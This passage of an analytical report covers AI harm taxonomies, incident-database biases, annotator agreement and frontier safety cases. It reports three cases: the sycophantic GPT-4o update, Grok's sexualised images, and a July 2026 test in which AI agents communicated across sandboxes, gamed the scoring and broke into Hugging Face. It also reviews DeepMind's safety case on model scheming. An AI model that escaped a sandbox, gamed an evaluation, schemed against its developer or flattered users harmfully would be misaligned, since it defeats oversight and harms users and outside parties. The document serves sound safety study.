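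Correcting for chance matters most for rare harms. Suppose two people each read the same 1,000 incident reports and mark 50 as harm to society, but only 25 of the reports they mark are the same. They also agree that 925 reports describe no such harm, so P_o is 0.95. But they would agree on 90.5 per cent of reports by chance alone (0.05² + 0.95²), so kappa is only 0.47. This better reflects their disagreement, since each person rejected half of the cases the other identified.

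A good overall kappa can also hide very unreliable categories. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) sorts organisations' responses to AI incidents. Its two human annotators had an overall kappa of 0.76, but only 0.17 for one type of response, protections against conflicts of interest. A language model agreed with each annotator more closely (0.84 and 0.88) than they agreed with each other. This suggests that a model can label at least as consistently as a person, but not necessarily accurately, because both can misread a vague report in the same way.

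Harms seem particularly difficult to label. For *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), a taxonomy of AI security incidents, three of the researchers, two of whom had much less background in the subject than the third, labelled the same five incidents and disagreed most about the harm. Five incidents are too few to prove much, but annotators who used Hoffmann and Frase's framework had similar trouble. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reports that better definitions, examples and questions reduced but did not eliminate their disagreements, partly because annotators have different cultural and personal experiences. Since people agree more readily about deaths than about discrimination, counts of physical injury are likely to be more precise than counts of rights violations or harm to society.

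Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model, GPT-6 Luna, to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. They also scored 272 of the papers themselves, and their initial agreement with the model, measured by kappa, was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining ideas. They then read the model's explanations and changed their own scores where the explanations convinced them, which raised the kappas to 0.68 and 0.62. The revised scores may well be better, but the higher kappas partly reflect how persuasive the explanations were.

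Overlapping categories cause a different kind of error. One risk in the MIT repository is that AI-generated content can spread false information, discrimination and privacy leaks. This risk fits three domains, but Rao and colleagues needed a single label for each risk. When they tested GPT-4o on the repository, it matched the human labels 83 per cent of the time, and many of the mismatches were defensible because the risk fitted more than one domain.

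Such errors can still distort a comparison if they mostly run in one direction. Of the repository's 967 risks, GPT-4o put 32 under malicious use and 26 under misinformation that the human labellers had put elsewhere, or about 3 percentage points in each case. Rao and colleagues used the human labels for researchers' risks but GPT-4o's labels for the incidents. If GPT-4o made the same errors at the same rate on the incidents, labelling alone could explain more than half of the 5-point gap between researchers and incidents on malicious use, and over a third of the 7-point gap on misinformation. Errors of this size could not explain the 18-point gap between developers and incidents on malicious use, so that finding is more reliable.

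### Incidents that reach the news

Incident counts have the attraction of describing harms that happened, so it is tempting to treat them as the correct answer against which to judge everyone's lists. But a harm enters a public database only if someone notices it, a journalist or other observer reports it, and a contributor submits the report. A harm's share of the database depends on how often it occurs and how likely each case is to be reported:

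share of harm i = nᵢrᵢ / Σ nⱼrⱼ

Here n is the number of cases, r is the probability that a case is reported, and the sum covers all harms. Suppose that in one year criminals commit 1,000 deepfake frauds, and faulty software wrongly stops 10,000 people's benefits. If one fraud in ten reaches the database but only one benefit error in 1,000, the database will contain 100 frauds and ten benefit errors, so fraud will look ten times as common as the errors when it is actually a tenth as common.

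For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) collected 499 generative AI incidents from two public databases and labelled them by hand, using 41 types of harm. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the incidents, and most of the 499 harmed people who had not been using the AI system. Li and colleagues warn that sensational and familiar subjects such as deepfake impersonation may be over-reported. Problems that companies discover during development may be under-reported, because companies have little reason to publicise them. People also conceal some uses of AI, such as unauthorised use at work.

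Slow harms are also harder to record as incidents, because both databases define an incident as a single event, and one requires it to be sudden. Clinicians' loss of skill, for example, is neither sudden nor a single event. Li and colleagues chose not to guess which incidents might be early signs of such harms, so their results cannot show how common the harms are. Rao and colleagues make a similar point about the low share of socioeconomic and environmental harm among incidents, and regard researchers' interest in it as far-sighted. The 4 per cent in their table is weak evidence that such harms are rare.

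Databases also differ in what they count as an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that some definitions of an AI incident include harm that could have happened, while others exclude it. The case in which Waymo cars entered a construction closure without hitting anyone would count only under the broader definition. Li and colleagues included some possible harms. In one case, a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down. Nobody knew whether the decision was right, so Li and colleagues assumed the worst and recorded a serious harm.

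Two careful studies of incidents can therefore reach opposite conclusions. Velázquez and colleagues had earlier used language models to classify 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, and found that most incidents harmed the system's user and that most were not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results to differences between generative AI and older systems. That is plausible, since a deepfake usually harms someone other than its maker. But the studies also used different labellers and categories. Separating these explanations would require labelling both sets of incidents by the same method.

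Combining databases does not solve the problem, because a large source can dominate the totals. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses 6,639 incidents to check a well-known ranking of security risks in language-model software. Of these, 6,297 come from databases of software vulnerabilities and only 342 from a collection of news reports about harm, so percentages for the whole corpus mostly describe software bugs. The researchers could check their labels by hand only for the security reports, and they treat their counts of other harms as less reliable. They acknowledge that a biased hiring tool is a real harm, but their taxonomy classes it as "out of scope" because it is not a vulnerability in a language model, so it does not appear in the ranking.

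Finally, each incident usually counts once, however serious it was. In the data that Rao and colleagues used, a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers counts the same as an image search in which the first female "CEO" was a Barbie doll. An assessor who divided a testing budget in proportion to incidents would also spend nothing on harms that have not happened yet. The database has no entry for an AI-assisted pandemic, but that is poor evidence about the risk from the next model, which may give much better laboratory advice than any model people have used so far.

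## Failures that one kind of evaluation missed and another would have shown

Incident counts show which harms reach the news, but not why an assessor missed them. Finding out why requires examining individual cases, including what the developer tested and who decided to go ahead. Three recent cases are documented well enough for this: a ChatGPT update that flattered its users, sexualised pictures that users made of real people with the chatbot Grok, and a cybersecurity test in which AI agents attacked another company.

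### A test for blaming the list

An incomplete list of harms is only one possible explanation for a failure. A developer may know about a harm and run out of time to test for it, or may expect a product to be so popular that it releases the product anyway. Four questions help to separate these causes:

1. Category. Did any list that the developer used include the harm?
2. Test. Did anyone test for it beforehand?
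3. Power to block. Could a bad result have stopped the release?
4. Warning. Did someone raise the problem, and did managers overrule them?

Suppose a vendor sells the triage assistant, which makes three times as many errors for one ethnic group. If the vendor's list had no heading for discrimination and nobody raised the subject, the list is the most likely reason the vendor missed the problem. If the list had the heading but nobody ran a test, the vendor was probably short of time or interest, because it could have compared error rates between groups with little work. If the vendor ran the test and ignored the result, a longer list would have made no difference. The managers already knew about the problem, which again suggests haste or incentives.

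The effects of a poor harm list and of commercial pressure can be hard to separate. If managers dismiss a tester's warning as vague, the list may be part of the cause, because it may have no category for what the tester noticed. Incentives can also shape the list, as when a company leaves off a harm because testing for it would be inconvenient. It helps to ask whether a better list would have caught the harm with the same staff, deadline and commercial pressure, and whether someone would have caught it with the same list but less pressure.

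### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company wanted the model to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Instead, the update made the model overly agreeable, which researchers call sycophancy. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

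Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects reports from users. In one, ChatGPT told a person who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. The brief also describes more serious cases, including a death, but these come from a newspaper investigation of ChatGPT in general, and the faulty version was in use for only a few days.

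OpenAI's staff watched the early reactions over the weekend and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

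The fault came from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

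The updated model then went through several checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Conversations with expert testers | How the model feels to use | Some testers found it slightly off |
| Safety evaluations, which could block a release | Mainly misuse, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
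| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's blocking evaluations were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". Sycophancy involves no malicious user, and the person it may hurt is a user who has asked an ordinary question and likes the answer. OpenAI also tested for some failures by the model itself, such as hallucination and deception, but mostly used the results to track progress over time. It had no release test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of the release process. Its frontier tests would not have helped, because the five criteria for choosing which risks they track require harm on the scale of thousands of deaths.

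The trial with users was misleading because people tend to enjoy flattery, so a more sycophantic model can get better ratings and the fault can look like an improvement. The trial also relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to the training. If a training signal rewards the wrong thing, a model trained on it will probably still score well on a test that uses the same signal.

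OpenAI had a category for the problem, since its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, included the instruction "don't be sycophantic". But nobody had connected that rule to a test. OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy, since Georgetown Law lists two public sets of sycophancy tests, one of them from Anthropic.

Managers also knew that some experienced testers felt uneasy about the update, but its test results were good and they chose to launch it. OpenAI now calls this the wrong decision. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers the company's biggest mistake to be trusting automated tests and user trials over its testers.

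That judgement is a little harsh, because the warning was vague. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not told its testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style. A heading for sycophancy in their instructions might have helped them recognise it, much as naming more diagnoses led more medical students to recommend a head scan. A specific complaint that the model praised people for stopping their medication would have been harder to dismiss than a feeling that the model was slightly off.

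Haste may also have contributed. Georgetown Law cites a *Financial Times* report from two weeks before the update that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. This evidence is circumstantial, since OpenAI had no sycophancy test to cut. A better explanation is that the company trusted its users' approval too much. If it had trusted ratings less, the testers' unease might have been enough to stop the update, even without new tests. A blocking test for sycophancy would probably have stopped it even under the same managers and deadline, so the choice of which harms could block a release was much to blame.

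### What OpenAI changed, and a comparison with xAI

In May 2025 OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to consider blocking launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when user trials look good and the only evidence of a problem is an indirect measure or a tester's judgement. For some releases, it planned to let volunteers test the model early and give direct feedback. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

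The experience of another company, Elon Musk's xAI, suggests that the commitment to block launches is more important than the new evaluations. xAI already had a sycophancy test when it released its chatbot Grok 4.1 in November 2025. In the test, which Anthropic devised, a user asks a question and suggests a wrong answer, for example that the fourth element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that the older Grok 4 behaved sycophantically 7 per cent of the time, while the two configurations of Grok 4.1 did so 19 and 23 per cent of the time. xAI released both configurations.

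xAI had a category and a test for sycophancy, and the result got clearly worse, but nothing happened. Its safety framework set no limit for sycophancy. The test also measures only part of what went wrong at OpenAI. A model could insist that the missing element is hydrogen and still congratulate someone on a reckless decision. Testing for that would require conversations in which the user wants approval for a bad plan. Finding out what months of approval do to people would require longer studies, like the four-week trial of chatbots and loneliness.

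### The Grok images of winter 2025–26

xAI was soon involved in a much more serious failure. Grok has a public account on the social network X, which xAI owned, and anyone could ask the account to alter a photograph and post the result. In late December 2025, users began asking it to remove the clothes of women and children in real photographs. Requests surged after 31 December, when Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in the nine days to 8 January. In the nine days before Musk's posts there had been 311,762.

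Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised.

| Source | Images examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues, for the *New York Times* | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or 1.8 million in nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Random sample of 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | About 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children, or 3 million in 11 days |
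| AI Forensics | Over 20,000 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |

The percentages differ partly because the three sources used different definitions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted swimwear as sexualised, while the newspaper's figure is a conservative estimate that covers only women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) describes clothing without judging whether an image was sexual. All three sorted images by content, which doesn't show whether the person pictured had agreed to the image, so none of the totals is a count of victims.

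The estimate for children is the most alarming and the least precise. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000 over 11 days. Even if every image in the sample was classified correctly, sampling error means the true number could be between about 18,500 and 27,500.

X restricted Grok's image generation to some paying users on 8 January. The following week it said that nobody could ask Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing, but Conger and colleagues found that Grok's own app and website still produced sexual images in private. The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to act against Grok. TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands of AI undressing deepfakes every hour* lists France, India, Australia and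 Brazil among the countries that opened investigations.

The British regulator, Ofcom, opened a case against X on 12 January, partly to examine whether X had properly assessed the risk of illegal content and the risks to children. The case was still open in October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

### Two companies' lists, and the gap between them

xAI (2025) had updated its safety framework on 30 December, the day before Musk's post. The framework covers two main categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control. Under malicious use, it concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, large-scale violence and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A further heading promises to address "operational and societal risks", but what follows is mostly about transparency and information security. Sexual images appear nowhere.

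The framework has two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on a standard test. A model that edited photos to undress anyone on request could meet both conditions, because neither covers image editing.

xAI did have a category for child abuse material elsewhere. The Grok 4.1 card mentions filters that reject requests for it, along with requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and self-harm. But the card gives results only for the biology and chemistry filters, which missed 3 per cent and 0 per cent of direct requests. It reports no test of image generation. The company could have run tests that it didn't publish, although the events of January suggest that any such tests were inadequate or that nobody acted on them.

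xAI's refusal policy left a wider gap for pictures of adults. It centred on requests with a clear intent to break the law, and altering a stranger's photograph to show them in a bikini is not clearly a crime everywhere. A rights assessor would have started by asking whom the system affects. That question leads fairly directly to the people in the photographs, who may never have used Grok, and to their rights to privacy and dignity.

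xAI even treated Grok's presence on X as a safety measure. The framework explains that staff can watch Grok's public conversations and respond rapidly to any risks that appear. Publicity did help outsiders to discover the problem. It also put millions of images in front of an audience, which was a large part of the harm, and X took eight days after Musk's post to impose its first restriction.

X had a separate legal duty to look for such harms under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services pose to society. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, finds that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. One covered child abuse material but called its spread a "low risk item" because X's existing controls were managing it. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it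 was legally either part of X or a related system. The European Commission has not yet finished its investigation.

X's reports listed the harm but did not cover the chatbot that would cause it. xAI's framework covered the chatbot but had no entry for that harm. Adding a heading to either document would have fixed only part of the problem. Someone at X would also have had to decide that a chatbot belonged in a report about a social network, and that decision about scope comes before any list of harms.

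### How far the list explains the Grok images

The case for blaming incentives is stronger for xAI than for OpenAI. xAI had launched a "Spicy Mode" for sexual content the previous August, so it was already selling something close to the harmful product. On 6 January, X's head of product announced, without mentioning the images, that the site had just had its highest engagement ever. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, and concludes that the company removed its safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

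The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't list sexual images among their catastrophic risks either, yet experts told Conger and colleagues that the scale and public nature of the images on X were unique. Because all four companies share this gap, it cannot explain why the disaster happened at only one of them. Much of the difference probably comes from each company's rules for users and choice of products, which are outside its framework.

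xAI had also shown that it would overlook its own limits. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* describes how the company released a coding model in August 2025 that was dishonest 71.9 per cent of the time, a week after publishing the 50 per cent limit. xAI argued that people would use the model for programming and not as a general assistant. A company that explains away one threshold might well have explained away another for sexual images.

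It is harder to say whether managers overruled a warning. Business Insider's *Behind Grok's sexy settings, workers review explicit and disturbing content* reports that some xAI workers told reporters they had come across AI-generated child abuse material, and that experts worried Grok's provocative features would make illegal content harder to weed out. Neither point shows that anyone objected to the image editor in particular and was overruled.

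An outside review of the product could have exposed the problem. On 22 January, Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated the risk from Grok "Unacceptable" after testing the app, the website and the account on X. The reviewers looked at what a child or teenager could do with each version, which is different from testing the model for information about viruses. But by then the reviewers already knew what to look for, so their review is only weak evidence that the same method would have found the problem in November.

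xAI's later documents have changed less than one might expect. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, still describes testing "with a focus on catastrophic risk". In its June framework, xAI (2026) expanded its list to four areas, which match the four named in the EU Code of Practice: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Sexual images are still missing, though xAI says it may assess other risks. The card for Grok 4.5 is broader. In it, xAI lists mental health and general output safety among the areas it documents.

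Lawmakers have done more to fill the gap. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material, as Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* records. The ban also covers companies that put a system on the market without reasonable measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), so a provider can't avoid it by saying it never intended the harm.

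Vergnolle wonders whether Europe needed a new rule when it had not enforced the old one. That is a fair criticism of the response to X, which already had a duty to assess the risk. But some laws did have a gap. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that Ofcom could not investigate standalone Grok for producing illegal images, because Britain's Online Safety Act doesn't cover images a chatbot generates in that way.

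### The July 2026 cybersecurity test

In both earlier cases, a developer concentrated on misuse or catastrophe and missed a more ordinary harm. In July 2026, a test for a catastrophic capability itself caused harm. OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work in separate sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them from affecting anything outside, but they communicated with one another and broke into Hugging Face.

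Greenblatt (2026), summarising an investigation at OpenAI, describes about 1,200 agents that used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, the agents found a general way to cheat on the test, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating. Wijk and Cotra, of the evaluator METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI for the investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

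Early accounts, including The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, said the agents were trying to steal the solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. OpenAI's test was about neither aim. It was meant to find out what a criminal could do with the model, and no criminal was involved in the incident.

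The investigation doesn't show that a taxonomy focused on misuse kept OpenAI's staff from seeing the test itself as a hazard. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' behaviour, so their findings can't establish what the test's designers had considered. Other evidence suggests that the hazard had not been overlooked. OpenAI had put the agents in sandboxes, which makes little sense unless someone had thought about what they might do outside. Similar escapes were also a known problem. The Decoder mentions incidents at Anthropic, and dozens more that METR had documented across the major AI companies.

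Constantin reported a mistake about the model's abilities, and that explanation fits the facts better. An assessor can include the right category of harm and still misjudge its probability, and a more complete list of harms doesn't correct that.

The timing of OpenAI's checks may also have mattered, because the harm occurred during an evaluation, before there was any release to block. OpenAI requires safeguards during development only for models it rates Critical, and it had not yet given any model that rating.

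Engineers in other industries would treat such a test as an operation with its own risks. A group of agents with strong hacking skills and any route to the internet is in a hazardous state by Leveson's definition, whatever the agents' aims. An assessor who started from that state would have asked how the sandboxes could fail and who would notice, though we cannot know whether the answers would have been good enough.

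### Similarities between the cases, and hindsight

| Question | GPT-4o update | Grok images | July 2026 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a category? | Yes, in the behaviour rules | For child abuse material, but not in xAI's framework | Probably, since OpenAI used sandboxes |
| Was there a test? | No | None published for images | Not known |
| Could a result block? | Not for sycophancy | Not for sexual images | Release checks came too late |
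| Did managers overrule a warning? | Yes, a vague one | Not established | Not established |
| Would a better list have been enough? | Perhaps | Probably not | Probably not |

In all three cases, the developer knew at least something about the harm. OpenAI had a rule against sycophancy, xAI had a filter for child abuse material, and the agents were in sandboxes. But in the first two cases, the document that named the harm did not influence the decision to release. When a company has several lists of harms, the important one is the one whose tests can stop a launch, and it tends to be the shortest.

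These cases are a poor sample, however, because they were selected for having gone wrong in public. People who know how something turned out also tend to overestimate how easily it could have been foreseen, which is known as hindsight bias. The testers' unease about GPT-4o looks significant now, but OpenAI has not published how often its testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be harmless.

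Suppose one update in 20 has a serious hidden fault, and testers have doubts about 80 per cent of the faulty updates and 30 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would doubt 40 faulty ones and 285 sound ones. Managers who ignored the doubts would be right about seven times out of eight. They might still be wrong to ignore them, because a week's delay does little harm compared with exposing 500 million people to a faulty model. But the decision would depend on how they weighed those harms, so a mistake would be less obvious than it seems in retrospect.

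Part of the contrast between the GPT-4o and xAI cases could also come from bias in the sources. Most of what is known about the GPT-4o update comes from OpenAI, which may be more comfortable admitting to a missing test than to commercial pressure. Critics of xAI are more inclined to blame commercial pressure than a missing test.

A fairer study would choose its cases before knowing which releases failed. On the day a developer releases a model, researchers could write down which harms its list omits, predict which of them will cause trouble, and check the predictions a year later. They would also have to include releases that went well despite a gap in the list.

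Even then they would mostly find harms that are quick and visible. All three failures came to light within days or weeks, because users shared what ChatGPT had told them, Grok posted its pictures publicly, and Hugging Face detected the break-in. A missing category is probably a more common cause of slow failures, such as clinicians' loss of skill, since nobody is looking for them and nothing forces anyone to notice.

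## Frontier safety cases and the harm named in their top-level claim

When OpenAI released its faulty GPT-4o update, it had a written rule against sycophancy, but nobody had to show that the update followed it. With a safety case, the developer has to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use, through a structured argument backed by evidence. The top-level claim is the statement that the developer sets out to prove, including the harm that the system will not cause.

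### Claim, argument, evidence and doubt

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses this general definition and divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives are what must be true for the system to be safe enough, the arguments are the reasons it is true, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope is the conditions under which this holds, such as the model version and who can use it. The developer writes the case, somebody else reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to make a decision. Everyone assumes the system is unsafe until the case convinces them otherwise.

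*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case more narrowly, as a structured rationale that AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, meaning large-scale devastation such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The estimated probability must be below a set limit, such as 0.1 per cent. Both teams chose to concentrate on catastrophe, though Clymer and colleagues note that "safety case" could refer to harmful bias in other contexts, and Buhl and colleagues accept that safety cases could address other risks.

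A very small case for the triage assistant might look like this:

- Claim: the assistant will under-rate no more than 4 per cent of urgent patients.
- Evidence: in a test on the records of 5,000 urgent patients, it under-rated 3 per cent.
- Argument: the records are recent and come from similar hospitals, so the test is a good guide to how the assistant will perform here.
- Doubt: this hospital treats far more elderly patients than the others.

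Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that could overturn a claim. Here the doubt leaves the test result intact but weakens the argument linking it to the claim. A report of a 6 per cent error rate at a neighbouring hospital would challenge the claim more directly. The vendor can deal with a defeater by gathering more evidence, changing the system or narrowing the claim. In a full safety case, the top-level claim branches into smaller claims, each of which needs its own argument and evidence.

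The harm in the top-level claim determines which branches the case needs. Clymer and colleagues propose that developers first describe the system and then turn "won't cause a catastrophe" into specific unacceptable outcomes, such as AI systems developing weapons of mass destruction. The rest of the case concerns those outcomes. The developer can leave out a hazard if the top-level claim would still be true even if that hazard caused harm.

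Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative objective under which a system is unacceptable if, in any year, it has at least a one in 10 million chance of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. If the triage assistant's errors killed 2,000 patients a year across 1,000 hospitals, each death would probably count as a separate event, so the vendor could meet the objective without mentioning missed diagnoses. Assuming that a system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise therefore protects people only from the harm named in the claim.

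A catastrophic claim also influences the kind of argument that developers use. Clymer and colleagues describe four kinds, which they expect developers to adopt roughly in this order as models become more powerful:

- inability: the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting
- control: it could not do so given the measures around it
- trustworthiness: it could, but it reliably behaves as intended
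- deference: AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers judge it to be safe.

An inability argument might work for pathogen design if the underlying model isn't capable enough in biology, but it can't work for missed diagnoses, because every triage tool makes some mistakes. A safety case about missed diagnoses has to show how often they happen and how many patients they hurt.

### DeepMind's case and its outside review

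In May 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a misaligned model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. They applied it to Gemini 2.5 Pro as used inside the company. The top-level claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The researchers argued that a misaligned model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm. They used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

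*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review by six outside reviewers, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They praised the case's clear structure and DeepMind's openness about several of its weaknesses. But they could not tell how much harm the case ruled out, because DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm" or classify harms by type, likelihood or ease of detection.

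In another paper, DeepMind researchers had described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They left the exact threshold to society but said a self-driving car crash would not count, because human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes. A company has good reason not to set that threshold alone, but outsiders cannot check a claim about an unstated amount of harm. The reviewers therefore wrote their own definition, based on New York's RAISE Act and British government guidance: a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

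Another problem is that the top-level claim, read literally, covers severe harm by any route, but the argument beneath it deals only with scheming. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind meant to include mistakes, or combined risks such as a person misusing a model that is also scheming. DeepMind's frontier safety framework did not resolve this, because its categories were misuse, misalignment and AI research, with none for mistakes or combined risks.

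Two accidents show that mistakes can cause large losses without any deception. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

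Only the CrowdStrike failure meets the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, since Knight Capital lost less than half of $1 billion. The CrowdStrike failure is strong evidence against DeepMind's premise that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It also undermines the broad top-level claim, because an AI system could make an equally expensive mistake. It is weaker evidence against a claim limited to scheming, since neither accident involved a scheming AI system. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind either limit the claim to scheming or add arguments about the other routes to harm.

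They also judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on the chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the underlying abilities in real use. For example, nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness were variations on one task.

DeepMind had limited contact with the reviewers. Before they started, Mary Phuong of DeepMind explained the intended top-level claim. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had deliberately worded it broadly, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not a model was scheming. DeepMind also had a chance to comment on a draft, but the published review includes no reply to the criticisms.

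The case could be defended as a research exercise, since researchers trying out a form of argument can reasonably leave some terms open. The reviewers held it to the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it for one. But DeepMind cited the case in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where a reader would naturally take it as evidence that the model was safe.

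### The criticism from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) raise a more basic objection than an undefined threshold, which is easy to fix. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, they argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and reputation of safety cases without much of the method. In older industries, engineers start a safety case when they start designing a system, and update it until the system is retired. Many AI researchers instead write about a finished model, and argue that it is safe to deploy because tests have not revealed a dangerous problem. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout development, so testing is only one part of the argument.

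Feakins and colleagues also question the practice of starting from catastrophe. Their example is a misspecified goal, one that fails to capture what the developer wants. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings to train GPT-4o is a plausible case. They ask who decides when such a goal becomes a hazardous event, whether it has to threaten billions of dollars in damage or a certain number of deaths, and whether it counts only if the system is superintelligent and scheming.

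They leave these questions open, but they also use the definitions in Guide 51, which suggest an answer. A hazard is any potential source of harm, so a misspecified goal is a hazard if it could hurt anyone. Assessors estimate its severity later, before they compare the risk with a threshold. A developer who names catastrophe in the top-level claim applies the threshold at the start, so nobody has to estimate the smaller harms.

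A top-level claim that covers only catastrophic harm can also hide the side effects of a safety measure. Feakins and colleagues imagine a developer who uses human ratings to train a model not to help with weapons. The training may make the model more sycophantic, and whoever is responsible for the risk may decide to accept that. In many industries, engineers would record this decision. A developer with a purely catastrophic claim would not need to, because more sycophancy would not make the claim false.

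Clymer and colleagues and Buhl and colleagues can fairly reply that they stated their scope openly and never denied that smaller harms matter. Feakins and colleagues' example has a similar scope. Its top-level goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and it covers two hazardous events: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims. The example is meant to show how evidence from every stage of development fits together, and it does so well. But it would not cover a misspecified goal that led to bad financial advice either.

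### A $10 million threshold for robot code

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) uses an invented company, RobotCorp, to show what happens when someone tries to reuse a safety case written for much larger harms. RobotCorp's robots work beside people in places such as car factories, and its chief executive wants an AI coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for them. Barrett and Bloomfield had also worked on the review of DeepMind's case, so the example develops their criticisms but doesn't test them independently.

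RobotCorp defines unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, so a single non-fatal injury would not qualify, however severe. The company adds up harm over the lifetime of the products that contain the agent's code, which means many small losses can together exceed the limit.

DeepMind's case was of little use to RobotCorp. It left defeaters unresolved and relied on Google's internal oversight, which a customer does not get with the model. Its threshold was also about a hundred times too high for RobotCorp, if DeepMind meant something close to the reviewers' $1 billion. The table separates the changes due to the lower threshold from those due to another company using the model.

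| Part of the case | DeepMind's version | What RobotCorp has to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Severe harm through scheming | Add smaller failures, such as a robot that kills one worker | Lower threshold |
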